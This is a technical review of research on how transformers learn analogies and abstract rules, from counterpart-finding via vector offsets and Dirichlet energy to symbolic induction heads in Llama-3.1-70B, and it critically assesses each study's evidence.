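Forty years later Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found similar geometry in word vectors, which a neural network learns from ordinary text. Nobody had trained the network on analogies, yet the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", landed near "queen". (The usual test rules out the three words in the question as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often one of the three.)

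In both cases, the step B − A comes from an example pair. The small transformer's prompt contains only a source entity and f, so the step has to come from f's own vector and be the same for every entity. In *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, Dats (2026) builds a similar constraint into a network's design, so that examples of the same relation differ by the same displacement. Minegishi and colleagues used an ordinary transformer, in which any such regularity has to come from training.

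### How relation labels reveal a counterpart

In the default task, each set has ten entities, which make 90 ordered pairs, and there are 10,000 possible relation labels. The labels are random, except that those leading out of the same entity must all differ, and they follow the same pattern in both sets. A training fact about a relation has three tokens (source, label, target), and the model has to predict the target. Facts about counterparts have the same form, with f in place of the label. The training data also include two-step facts, where two labels in a row lead from one entity to another through a third.

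Suppose label 417 leads from a to b in the first set. There are so many labels that another pair in the same set is unlikely to have label 417; on average, fewer than one label per data set occurs twice by accident. The only other fact with label 417 is therefore usually in the second set. If it leads from x to y there, the two facts together show that x is the counterpart of a and y the counterpart of b. Each entity takes part in 18 such pairs, nine as the source and nine as the target, so the data contain 18 separate clues to a counterpart that the model has never seen.

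A little algebra shows how these clues could turn into geometry. Write a′ for the counterpart of a and b′ for the counterpart of b, and imagine a model that handles every relation by addition, so that label *r* has a vector that leads from a to b and also from a′ to b′:

b = a + *r*
b′ = a′ + *r*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives b′ − b = a′ − a. Every two entities in a set have a label between them, so the displacement from an entity to its counterpart must be the same for all ten pairs. The second set is therefore an exact copy of the first, shifted by that displacement. If f equals the displacement for one pair, it equals the displacement for every pair, including those the model never saw.

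Training doesn't have to produce this solution. Most labels occur in only two of these three-token facts, one per set. A network could memorise both facts without giving the two sets the same arrangement.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved in *Feature Resemblance* that training can align vectors in a related task, which involves entities that share a property. In their example, a model is trained on the statements that pikas have feathers, finches have feathers and pikas are birds, then tested on whether it concludes that finches are birds. (Real pikas are furry mammals, but the test concerns only whether the property transfers.) They analysed a simplified transformer block with an attention step, a value matrix *V* and a linear output layer. "Pika" and "finch" both have to lead to "feathers", so training pushes *V*·pika and *V*·finch in the same direction. The weights start so small that this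 push soon dominates, and the cosine between the two vectors approaches 1. When the output layer then learns that *V*·pika leads to "bird", *V*·finch leads there too.

The proof requires the "feathers" facts to occur more often than the "bird" facts, although equal frequencies also worked in experiments. If the model learns the "bird" facts before it learns what the two entities have in common, it fits all the training facts but fails the test.

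The proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't fully cover the counterpart task. Pika and finch have the same answer, but in the counterpart task the same label leads from a to b and from a′ to b′. If a and a′ had identical vectors, the model would give the same answer for both. The proof makes it plausible that shared training facts draw the vectors of counterparts together, but it doesn't explain why a constant offset should remain between them.

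### From the prompt to the answer

At test time the prompt has two tokens, a source entity *e* and f, and the model predicts the answer from f's position. Leaving out the normalisation steps, and writing α for the attention weight on the source, the residual stream there after the attention step is

*x* = f + α·*Me* + (1 − α)·*M*f

Here *M* combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. The vector *x* is close to *e* + f if α·*Me* is close to *e* and the last term is small. The MLP then adds another vector before the model scores the possible answers.

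So "source + f" simplifies what the network computes, and it could be wrong in two ways. *M* might turn the source's vector into something quite different before the network adds it. The MLP might also do much of the computation, since its 512 hidden units are more than enough to store ten answers.

### Three measurements during training

Minegishi and colleagues tracked three quantities through training and compared each with the probability that the model gives to the correct counterpart.

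The Dirichlet energy measures how far apart counterparts are:

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the embedding of entity *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* and *j* are counterparts and 0 otherwise, so *E* adds up the squared distances between counterparts. *E* had already fallen a long way by the time performance on counterparts improved. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings also show that the two sets have no common arrangement at the start but clearly have one by step 1,000.

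The attention score, α, is the weight with which f's position attends to the source. It also tended to rise before performance did. It is the least informative of the three measurements, because information about the source can reach f's position only through the attention head. A model that had merely memorised the training pairs would need that head just as much.

The parallelism score compares the step that the model needs with the step that f supplies:

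cos(*u*ₜ − *h*ₛ, *h*_f)

Here *h*ₛ is the source's embedding, *h*_f is f's embedding and *u*ₜ is the target's output vector, which the model uses to score the target as an answer. The parallelism score is 1 when *h*_f points exactly in the direction from *h*ₛ to *u*ₜ. It rose together with performance, on both training and held-out pairs. In a model with separate input and output vectors, the parallelism score and the Dirichlet energy measure different things because the energy uses the target's input embedding. The input embeddings of counterparts could then move closer together without *h*ₛ + *h*_f matching *u*ₜ.

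Two other results also fit the proposed mechanism. In runs with 1,000 relation labels instead of 10,000, the model learned to find counterparts but later lost the ability, and the energy rose again as the ability disappeared. Minegishi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from two entities' embeddings whether they stand in a given relation, using the score *h*ᵢᵀ*Wh*ⱼ, where *W* is a learned matrix. The probe was right 81.1% of the time. Over training, a measure of how strongly *W* responds to f's direction fell from 0.624 to 0.108. If *W* hardly responds to f, adding f to an entity's embedding hardly changes its relation scores, as expected if this step moves the entity into the other set and keeps its role.

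### What Dirichlet energy can and can't detect

The algorithm needs the displacement between counterparts to be constant, but Dirichlet energy measures how large the displacement is. Suppose a, b and c are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their counterparts are each three units higher, at (0, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 4). Adding f = (0, 3) to any source then gives its counterpart, yet the energy is 3² + 3² + 3² = 27, counting each pair once.

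Halving all six vectors changes the displacement to (0, 1.5) and lowers the energy to 6.75, but the arrangement is exactly as good as before. Now suppose a, b and c are back at their original positions, and their counterparts are each one unit away in different directions, at (0, −1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The energy is only 3, the lowest of all, but no single f leads from every source to its counterpart.

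If *d*ᵢ is the displacement for pair *i*, *d̄* is the average displacement and *n* is the number of pairs, the energy splits into two parts:

*E* = *n*‖*d̄*‖² + Σ ‖*d*ᵢ − *d̄*‖²

The first part depends on the length of the common offset. The second depends on how much the offsets of individual pairs differ from it, and only this second part matters for the algorithm.

| Arrangement | Energy | Due to the common offset | Due to disagreement | Share of total energy | Does one f work? |
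|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0.28 | Yes |
| The same, halved | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Close but inconsistent | 3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.06 | No |

The energy measure comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They placed unrelated words on a grid, gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk from word to neighbouring word, and checked whether the model's vectors for neighbours moved closer together. The measure suits this task better because neighbours in a grid should be close. They point out that the energy is also zero if all the vectors are identical, so they repeated the analysis with standardised vectors and got similar but noisier results.

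*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of items. The table's "share of total energy" does the same for the six points. This removes the effect of shrinking but still ranks the inconsistent arrangement above the perfect offset.

Shrinking embeddings probably don't explain why the energy falls in the small transformer. Minegishi and colleagues note that embeddings can keep growing after performance levels off, which raises the energy, and by default they don't use weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights. But we can't tell from their energy curve whether the pairs' offsets became more alike or just shorter.

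The parallelism score is closer to what the algorithm requires, but a high score may mean only that f points from the first set towards the second. In the first arrangement above, the step from a to its true counterpart is (0, 3), which has a cosine of 1 with f. The step from a to the wrong counterpart at (0, 4) also has a cosine of 1, and the step to the other wrong counterpart, at (1, 3), has a cosine of 0.95. The score should therefore be compared with scores for the wrong members of the second set.

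### One held-out pair

Since the measurements leave room for doubt, the model's accuracy on held-out prompts matters a lot. By default, Minegishi and colleagues keep a tenth of the counterpart facts out of training, but they don't state how many facts that is. Twenty entities make ten pairs, so a tenth is one pair. They average over three training runs, so each default result rests on at most three different test questions. Their illustration of the order in which abilities appear uses ten entities, or five pairs, where a tenth would be half a pair, presumably rounded up to one.

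Even so, the model is unlikely to have succeeded by luck. If it had learned only that some member of the second set follows f, and guessed among the ten, it would be right in all three runs about one time in a thousand.

A more serious worry is that the network could find the held-out answer by elimination, though its training doesn't make this easy. With one pair held out, nine of the ten members of the second set are already the counterpart of something else, so a person could identify the tenth without looking at any relation labels. But training on a prompt that ends in f raises the score of the correct answer and lowers the scores of all other tokens. The held-out target is never the correct answer after f in training, so these prompts only lower its score. A network that ignored the relations would therefore be more likely to repeat one of the nine familiar answers.

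Experiments also provide evidence against elimination. Minegishi and colleagues replaced some of the labels in the second set with random ones, and performance on held-out counterparts got steadily worse as they replaced more. When they instead removed enough of the relation facts, the ability did not appear. Neither experiment changed the counterpart facts, so elimination would have worked as well as before, and the model must be using information from the relations.

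Holding out more pairs makes elimination less useful. At a ratio of 0.9, the model is trained on one counterpart fact and fails to infer the other nine. This failure is consistent with elimination, which would leave nine candidates, but the idealised algorithm should succeed here. If the relation facts alone aligned the two sets, a single pair would be enough to determine f. The counterpart facts probably also help align the sets, so that the model needs a good number of them before it can infer the rest. A middling ratio is a better test, because with five of ten pairs held out, elimination leaves a one-in-five guess while the relation labels still determine every answer.

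Larger versions of the task come close to this test. Minegishi and colleagues divided 100 entities into two sets of 50, four sets of 25 or five sets of 20. Each set after the first had its own symbol like f. If they kept the ratio of 0.1, the version with two sets has five held-out pairs and the version with five sets has eight. The model learned to find held-out counterparts in every version, fastest with five sets. These runs are better evidence for a general procedure than those on the small default version, but most measurements of the mechanism come from the small version.

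In one variant, Minegishi and colleagues removed f. The model saw three entities from the first set and the counterparts of two of them, and had to supply the third counterpart. It could still learn to do this, but less accurately. Without f to add, the model has to get the offset from the entities in the prompt. Based on the parallelogram, it might subtract an entity from its counterpart and add the difference to the third entity, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

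### Similar signs in language models

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open language models. These models have to pick up the relations from the prompt, with no training on the task. The main prompt has two sets of entities. In the first, relation a leads from entity 1 to entity 2, and relation b leads from entity 1 to entity 3. In the second, a leads from entity 6 to entity 4, and b leads from entity 6 to entity 7. Given that 1 corresponds to 6, the model has to find what corresponds to 3. The answer is 7, because b leads from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 7.

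The smaller model gave 7 a probability of 0.74, but its success depended on the notation. When the prompt used relation names and an f symbol like those in the small transformer's task, the model gave 6 a higher probability (0.41) than 7 (0.27). When the prompt used bare numbers, without the brackets and the letter that had marked them as entities, 7 ranked third, at 0.09. This is a poor result by the criterion that an abstract rule shouldn't depend on a prompt's format.

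For the main prompt, they computed the Dirichlet energy at each layer from the entities' hidden states (their residual stream vectors) and used the logit lens to track the probability of the right answer, 7. In both models, the energy began to fall in the later layers, and the probability of 7 rose at about the same point. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the two sets were only weakly aligned at layer 7 but clearly aligned by layer 21. This alignment develops from layer to layer within a single run, whereas in the small transformer it develops during training. A linear probe on the larger model usually found the answer in earlier layers than the logit lens did, so the lens probably detected it late.

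Longer prompts, with four, five or seven entities in each set, gave the same pattern, with the answer emerging in later layers as the sets grew. Llama models behaved similarly. But these longer prompts allow two shortcuts. They list the counterpart of every entity except the last, so the answer is the only member of the second set left over. Adding a fixed number also works for the last few entities. In the version with four entities, 3 corresponds to 7 and 4 corresponds to 8, and the versions with five and seven entities end in the same way. Minegishi and colleagues had rejected an earlier prompt because the model could solve it by adding a fixed number. So the longer prompts don't show that the models used the relations.

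The natural-language test used E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice questions that each ask which pair of words has the same relation as a given pair. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the energy between the given pair and the correct option fell across the layers, and the probability of the correct option rose afterwards. These questions avoid the problems of the artificial prompts, but the comparison doesn't include the energy for the wrong options. If all the options move closer to the given pair in later layers, the fall is unrelated to finding the right one.

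The language-model experiments also test only half of the proposed mechanism. They look for alignment between counterparts, but not for a vector that a model adds to get from one to the other. Finding alignment also doesn't show that a model uses it. Lepori and colleagues gave open models, including Gemma 3, a random walk over a grid of words followed by several examples of a rule such as "move two squares down". The models' hidden states reflected the grid, but on a four-by-four grid the models applied the rule correctly only about 40% of the time. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%. These models could follow the rule, but they mostly failed to apply it to the layout in their hidden states.

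Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that several of their claims about the mechanism rest mainly on correlations, and say the next step is to use activation patching and change the vectors' geometry directly. The small transformer would be an easy place to start. One could replace f's embedding with the average displacement from source to target over the nine training pairs, or switch off the MLP. If the model works by adding f to the source, it should still find the tenth counterpart in either case.

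## When does training produce a general rule instead of memorised answers?

Adding f to a source entity gives the right counterpart only if training has lined up the two sets of entities, which often doesn't happen. Minegishi and colleagues varied the data, the training settings and the size of their transformer. Under several of these conditions, the model learned its training facts but never found the held-out counterparts.

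### What decides whether the small transformer succeeds

In successful runs, the model's abilities appear in a regular order. It first fits its training facts, then completes held-out two-step facts, and finally finds held-out counterparts.

The same changes affect the two later abilities differently. The default setup has 10,000 relation labels, holds out a tenth of the counterpart facts, and uses no weight decay. The model has one layer and a width of 128, meaning that its residual stream vector contains 128 numbers.

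| Change | Held-out counterparts | Held-out two-step facts |
|---|---|---|
| More entities | Much slower | Slower |
| 100 relation labels | Fails | Succeeds |
| 1,000 relation labels | Succeeds, then fades | Succeeds |
| 90% of counterpart facts held out | Fails | Little effect |
| Many relation facts missing | Fails | Succeeds |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | Faster | Succeeds |
| Weight decay of 1 | Fails | Succeeds |
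| Width 64 | Almost always fails | Slower |
| Width 512 | Less reliable than 128 or 256 | Faster |

Minegishi and colleagues attribute the failure with 100 labels to a lack of variety, because the model tells entities apart by their relations and so needs many different ones. A rough calculation suggests a more specific reason. Each set has 90 ordered pairs of entities, so with 100 labels there will be about 36 cases per set where two pairs share a label by chance. If one label leads from a to b and also from c to d, a model that handles relations by addition needs b − a = d − c. Thirty-six such equations would usually force all ten entities onto a single point. With 1,000 labels there are only three or four such equations, which ten separate points can satisfy.

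Weight decay was off in the runs with 1,000 labels, so it can't be what made the model lose its ability to find counterparts. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the model keeps fitting its training facts more closely and that this disrupts the alignment between the two sets, but they didn't test this explanation. Because the ability can disappear during training, a researcher who examined only the final model might wrongly conclude that it had never learned to find counterparts.

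Weight decay also has mixed effects. A little speeds up the learning of counterparts, but a value of 1 prevents it, while two-step facts remain easy to learn. This only partly fits the common view that shrinking the weights favours general solutions over memorised ones.

Deeper models did worse at first, and the two sets weren't aligned in a four-layer model. But Minegishi and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every model, and deeper models also did well when they tried other rates. The early result is therefore weak evidence that larger models fail to learn the general solution because they have more room to memorise. The learning rate might also explain the poor result at width 512, since they report no such search for wider models. Small differences between settings don't mean much either, because each default run tests only one held-out pair.

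### Attributes spread between entities with similar vectors

Xu and colleagues offer a theory of why some training data lead to transfer and other data don't. They define analogy as an inference about attributes: if two entities share some properties and one has a further property, the other probably has it too. This is quite different from Gentner's theory, in which people discard attributes and carry over relations. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition also covers analogies between pairs, if each pair counts as one object, but they test only single entities.

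In their simplified transformer, as described earlier, training on a shared property aligns the vectors that the value matrix *V* produces for the two entities. All the embeddings are random and perpendicular to one another, so this likeness comes entirely from training. Early in training, each fact about an entity *e* changes *V*·*e* by roughly

(1 − *p*) · *w*

where *w* is the output layer's initial vector for the right answer and *p* is the probability the model currently gives that answer. So *V*·*e* moves towards the answers that the training facts give for *e*.

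Take the earlier example, where the model learns that finches and pikas have feathers and that pikas are birds, and suppose each "feathers" fact appears κ times as often as the "bird" fact. In units of one such change, and ignoring the small random starting values,

*V*·finch ≈ κ·*w*(feathers)
*V*·pika ≈ κ·*w*(feathers) + *w*(bird)

The two output vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the cosine between *V*·finch and *V*·pika is about κ/√(κ² + 1). This formula gives 0.71 for κ = 1, 0.95 for κ = 3 and 0.98 for κ = 5. In experiments with one-layer models, Xu and colleagues measured cosines of 0.67, 0.92 and 0.94. The models made every inference correctly at all three values of κ, even when the cosine was only 0.67.

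The same reasoning explains why the order of training matters. If the model first learns that finches and pikas both have feathers, their two vectors align, and the later fact that pikas are birds transfers to finches. If it instead first learns that finches have feathers and that pikas are birds, *V*·finch points towards "feathers" and *V*·pika towards "bird", so the vectors are nearly perpendicular. When the model later learns that pikas have feathers, it can fit this fact by changing only the output layer, which doesn't affect what it predicts for finches.

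The proof freezes *V* after the first stage, which makes this outcome easier to reach. But Xu and colleagues got the same result when they trained every weight in both stages. A 12-layer model with GPT-2's design made 100% of the inferences when it learned the shared property first and 0.7% when it learned that property last. There were 100 pairs of entities, so guessing would give about 1%.

The theory's remaining result concerns two-step inference, in which a model learns that Rex is a dog and that dogs have tails, and has to conclude that Rex has a tail. Training on "Rex is-a dog" moves *V*·Rex towards the output vector for "dog", but training on "dog has tail" moves *V*·dog towards the output vector for "tail", so Rex and dog don't align. Xu and colleagues add facts they call identity bridges, such as "a dog is a dog", which move *V*·dog towards the output vector for "dog" too. The GPT-2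 model made 99.7% of the two-step inferences with the bridges and none without them.

The transformer trained by Minegishi and colleagues learned two-step facts early and without any bridges, which seems to conflict with the theory. But it was trained on many examples of two-step facts, with both relations in each prompt, while the model in the theory is trained on none.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on sentences such as "Chair is used for resting", "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture", then asked for the category of a chair:

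| Model | All facts together | Shared property first | Shared property last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Every model scored lowest when it learned the shared property last, as the theory predicts. These scores were still far above the near-zero scores in the synthetic tests, probably because the models had already learned in pretraining that chairs are furniture. The similarity measurements are weaker evidence. In Qwen-3-8B, the cosines between full vectors barely differed between the three conditions, and the predicted pattern appeared only when the researchers kept just the strongest 20% of MLP activations.

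This mechanism works by likeness rather than by recall or a rule. Training determines which entities the model treats as alike, and the model then applies the attributes of one to the others.

### A rule entry that training never shows

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task on which judging by similarity gives the wrong answer. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change at once according to a fixed rule. Here, a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is called XOR, or parity.

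Three cells can form eight patterns, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries. Gray hid one entry by ignoring the model's errors at every cell where that pattern occurred. Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, for which the right answer is 0. Changing one cell gives 010, 100 or 111, and the answer for all three is 1. Changing two cells gives 000, 011 or 101, with the answer 0, and changing all three gives 001, with the answer 1. Let a method give weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ to known patterns that differ in one, two and three cells. The support for the right answer minus the support for the wrong one is

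3*w*₂ − 3*w*₁ − *w*₃

If closer patterns always get at least as much weight as more distant ones, this can't be positive. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods of interpolation (prediction from similar training cases).

The training data still contain indirect evidence about the hidden entry. The model predicts four steps in a row, using its predicted probabilities at each step as input for the next. A wrong value in a hidden cell therefore causes errors in visible cells one step later, and training to reduce those errors also corrects the hidden value. Gray used an equation solver to check that one step of the automaton is not enough to determine the hidden values, but two steps determine them completely.

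The two-layer transformer can recover the missing entry, but not reliably. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs got at least 70% of the hidden cells right. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the six patterns that had failed in every run, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded on four of these patterns, but only three and four runs did on the other two. The best models got every hidden cell right. Accuracy on hidden cells typically stayed near zero until accuracy on visible cells reached about 85%, then rose sharply. Before that point, the model makes so many other errors that those caused by the hidden entry hardly stand out.

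Gray reports extracting an exact XOR computation from two successful models. The method fits the model's output with a polynomial in the left, centre and right cells (*L*, *C* and *R*). For XOR the polynomial is

*L* + *C* + *R* − 2*LC* − 2*LR* − 2*CR* + 4*LCR*

apart from an overall scale. The fitted coefficients have about the right proportions, with interaction terms ranging from −25.3 to 46.1. But a polynomial with all eight of these terms (including a constant) can fit any function of three cells exactly. The perfect fit therefore confirms what the model outputs for each pattern, not how it computes it.

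Before the first layer, a linear probe at a cell's position can't detect the neighbours' values. After that layer, a probe correctly identifies each neighbour's value about 75% of the time, but the XOR only 57% of the time. After the second layer, it correctly identifies the XOR 98% of the time. This fits a procedure that first collects the neighbours' values and then combines them.

The model needed evidence about the hidden entries themselves, so its success probably doesn't mean that it noticed the parity pattern in seven entries and extended it to the eighth. On a rule with five-cell neighbourhoods and 8 of its 32 entries hidden, the model got 96.7% of hidden cells right when it trained on several steps. With one-step training it got 63.1%, about what it would get by always giving the most common answer. Gray also proves that a single transformer layer can run any three-cell rule, using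 two attention heads to fetch the neighbours and eight MLP units that each detect one pattern. This design is a look-up table, which isn't a rule in Marcus's sense.

Success depends heavily on how many of a rule's entries are hidden. On the five-cell rule, all ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 entries hidden, but none did with 16 hidden. On another five-cell rule, all ten succeeded with 24 hidden. The share that can be hidden varies because rules differ in how much can be inferred about the hidden entries from the visible ones.

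Another experiment chained together two operations on whole numbers, chosen from seven that included XOR and OR. Gray left one of the 49 ordered pairs out of training, then asked the model to identify both operations from their results and apply them to a new number. Each operation still appeared in other training chains, so this tested whether the model could combine familiar operations in a new way. Averaged over all 49 choices of held-out pair, the model was right 41.8% of the time, while the best of three simpler methods averaged 4.3%.

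### Symbols that training never shows

Marcus's ideal was a rule that extends to any item, including items absent from training. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers can partly achieve this. They study templates, which are strings with placeholders. In the simplest task, strings that match αα get the label "same" and strings that match αβ get "different". A model trained on AA, BB and AB then has to label CC and CD.

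Ordinary fully connected networks provably fail at such tasks, however much data they get. They compare strings position by position, and CC has no symbol in common with AA or AB, so it is equally unlike both. Attention also compares positions within a string, so it can detect that the two symbols of CC match, as those of AA do. The proof for transformers covers a very wide one-layer model in which only the final layer is trained and all other weights are random. This model still judges new strings by their similarity to training strings, but its features include which symbols match, so it can give the same answers as a rule would.

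With probability close to 1 − δ, the model's error is at most

*C*·√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + *C*·√(1/ρ)

where *n* is the number of training examples, ρ measures their variety and *C* is a constant that depends on the task. The variety is 1 divided by the probability that the most common symbol appears in an example. If each example draws two symbols at random from *m*, every symbol appears with probability 2/*m*, so ρ = *m*/2. Using four times as many symbols halves the second term. Adding examples with the same symbols does nothing to it. The theorem doesn't say how many symbols are enough in practice, because it gives no value for *C*. In the experiments, even a task with two templates took a very large number of examples.

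The result changes when the answer is itself a symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues study a task in which the model copies one symbol, so A gives A and B gives B. They prove that, for models with very long embeddings, the start of training does not reduce the error on symbols absent from the training data. Training changes the weights only along the embeddings of familiar symbols, and a new symbol's random embedding is almost perpendicular to all of them. In effect, the model learns to copy each symbol separately, which Marcus warned could happen in networks with distributed representations. This problem is less severe for language models because nearly every token in their vocabulary occurs in training.

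Boix-Adserà and colleagues propose two small changes to attention heads, each adding one trainable number per head. One raises the attention score between positions that hold the same token. The other lets the head pass a token's vector along unchanged, which helps the model copy new symbols. On template tasks, these changes cut the data needed by about a factor of ten. Ordinary training may produce something similar, because some heads in the pretrained GPT-2 already attend more to matching tokens. The pretrained GPT-2 also learned to tell ABA from ABB better than a model with random starting weights.

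### Patterns that training never shows

In those template tasks only the symbols are new, so a model can store the templates in its weights. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, tested small transformers on new patterns made from familiar symbols. Each pattern is a string of eight letters that uses A, B and C, such as ABCABCAB. A prompt contains four versions of one pattern with digits in place of the letters, such as 12312312 and 45645645, and the model has to predict the last digit of the fourth. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the patterns and tested them on the rest.

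All five three-layer models got at least 98% of these digits right. Of five two-layer models, four got at least 96% right and one got about 60%. Four one-layer models failed, although they could list the different digits in each example. The one-layer transformer in the theorem has an easier task because it doesn't have to work out the pattern from the prompt.

The test patterns were probably less new than they seem. Al-Saeedi and Härmä report 1,806 patterns after removing duplicates, but their conditions allow only 903 that differ by more than a renaming of the letters. Exactly 1,806 strings that begin with A meet those conditions, so the set seems to include each pattern twice, with B and C swapped. If so, a random split would put the swapped versions of about four-fifths of the test patterns in the training data. But a model that knew just those patterns and guessed among three digits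 for the rest would score only about 87%, so the better models must also have solved many new patterns.

In the successful models, Al-Saeedi and Härmä found what they call an abstraction head. As the model works through a later example, this head attends to the position in the first example that corresponds to the next digit. In the prompt that begins 33117737 and 66227767, for instance, it attends from the first 6 to the second 3. The correct next digit is 6, so the head or some later component has to turn "the same digit again" into a 6. The attention pattern doesn't show how this happens, and Al-Saeedi and Härmä didn't switch the head off to see whether the model needs it. When they listed each example's digits at the start of the prompt, every two-layer model eventually solved the task, some without such a head.

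## How do large language models complete patterns made of arbitrary tokens?

Large language models can continue ABA and ABB patterns without special training on them. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B 2,000 prompts made of random words, it got 95% right after seeing two examples. Repeating one of the last two words at random would score about 50%. Yang and colleagues propose that different groups of attention heads carry out three successive stages: identifying the role that the last word of each example fills, predicting the role of the missing word, and finding the word itself.

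### One prompt, step by step

For example, a prompt could contain "cup^tree^cup" and "blue^nine^blue", each followed by a line break, and then "fork^moon^". The last token is the caret after "moon", and the model has to predict "fork" next.

Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the third word of each finished example. At the second "cup", such a head forms a query that contains the word "cup", which matches the key of the first "cup". The value contains the matched word's place in the example, whereas an ordinary copying head would pass along the word itself. The head therefore writes something like "same as the first word" into the residual stream at the second "cup". Yang and colleagues treat this as a variable, A. In "tree cup cup", the query would match the second word, and the head would write B.

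Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the next word is the third word of an example. Their queries encode that position and match the keys at the third words of the finished examples. The values there contain the A that earlier heads wrote. The symbolic induction heads copy this A to the end of the prompt, which then encodes that an A comes next, but not which word that is.

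Retrieval heads, in the late layers, also act at the end of the prompt. The query contains the predicted role, A. The key at "fork" contains A, the key at "moon" contains B, and the values contain the words. The query matches the key at "fork", so the head adds "fork" to the residual stream, which raises the logit for "fork".

The last stage works only if "fork" already has the mark A. Symbol abstraction heads can't provide that mark by matching words, because no word in the unfinished example has occurred before. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a vector for the role to the residual stream at each word. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described a similar mechanism in 2024, in which language models use shared "binding IDs" to track which attribute belongs to which entity. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the same mechanism marks "fork" and "moon".

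### The evidence from Llama-3.1-70B

The two kinds of prompt pair described earlier separate a word's role from the word itself. Yang and colleagues shifted the answer in the predicted direction by copying values from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt, either at the third words in early layers or at the end of the prompt in middle layers. When they used pairs that differed only in the order of the last two words, the effect appeared at the end of the prompt in later layers. These effects occur in the order that the three stages require.

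They then patched one head at a time. The ICML version of their paper uses 200 prompt pairs for each stage, up from 20 in the earlier version. To decide which heads to count, they randomly swapped the patched and unpatched results 5,000 times and set a threshold that would leave less than a 5% chance of any head exceeding it by luck. Only a small share of the model's 5,120 heads exceeded it.

The attention patterns of these heads are also consistent with their proposed roles. Symbol abstraction heads attend from the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attend to the third words of the examples, and retrieval heads attend to "fork" when the rule is ABA or "moon" when it is ABB. For the abstraction and induction heads, the pattern is stronger for the second example than for the first.

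Representational similarity analysis tested what the queries, keys, values and outputs contain. In each cell below, the first number is the correlation with the pattern that roles predict, and the second is the correlation with the pattern that words predict:

| Heads | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
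| Symbolic induction | see below | see below | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

Most of this matches the proposal. The main exception is the keys of the symbol abstraction heads. These keys should represent words, since the head has to match one "cup" with another, but their similarities follow roles much more closely. Yang and colleagues describe the keys as a mixture of the two. The mechanism can still work, because a query can match the part of a key that represents the word, regardless of the rest.

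An ordinary induction head looks up what came before, so a symbolic induction head might use its queries and keys to look up the previous role. It could instead look up the position within the example. The rules ABA and ABB can't distinguish these possibilities, so Yang and colleagues ran a separate experiment with the four-word rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The queries and keys correlated much more strongly with position (0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys) than with the previous role (0.33 and 0.29).

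The outputs of the first two groups are only partly independent of the words. A linear probe trained to tell ABA from ABB using one set of words was over 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different words. The role pattern was weaker on prompts that the model got wrong. The correlation was 0.49 on errors and 0.63 on correct answers for symbolic induction heads, and 0.47 and 0.52 for symbol abstraction heads.

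To test whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues ablated them cumulatively, starting with those that had the highest causal mediation scores. The probability of the right answer soon fell to about zero for all three types. When they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, or random heads, they had to remove most of the model's heads to lower the probability as much.

### Induction heads and function vectors

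Symbolic induction heads resemble the already known ordinary induction heads, which copy literal tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary induction heads emerge abruptly in training, just as models get much better at learning from examples in the prompt. These heads are very important for predicting repeated sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated them in three language models that had to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did only somewhat better than chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

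Yang and colleagues tested whether symbolic induction heads are the same as ordinary induction heads. They gave Llama a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once, and measured how strongly each head attends from a token to the one that followed its previous occurrence. This score barely correlates with the causal mediation score for symbolic induction heads (*r* = 0.11, or 0.13 in the earlier version), which shows that most of them aren't just strong ordinary induction heads. A few heads could still do both jobs, because one score measures an attention pattern and the other measures a causal effect on a different kind of prompt.

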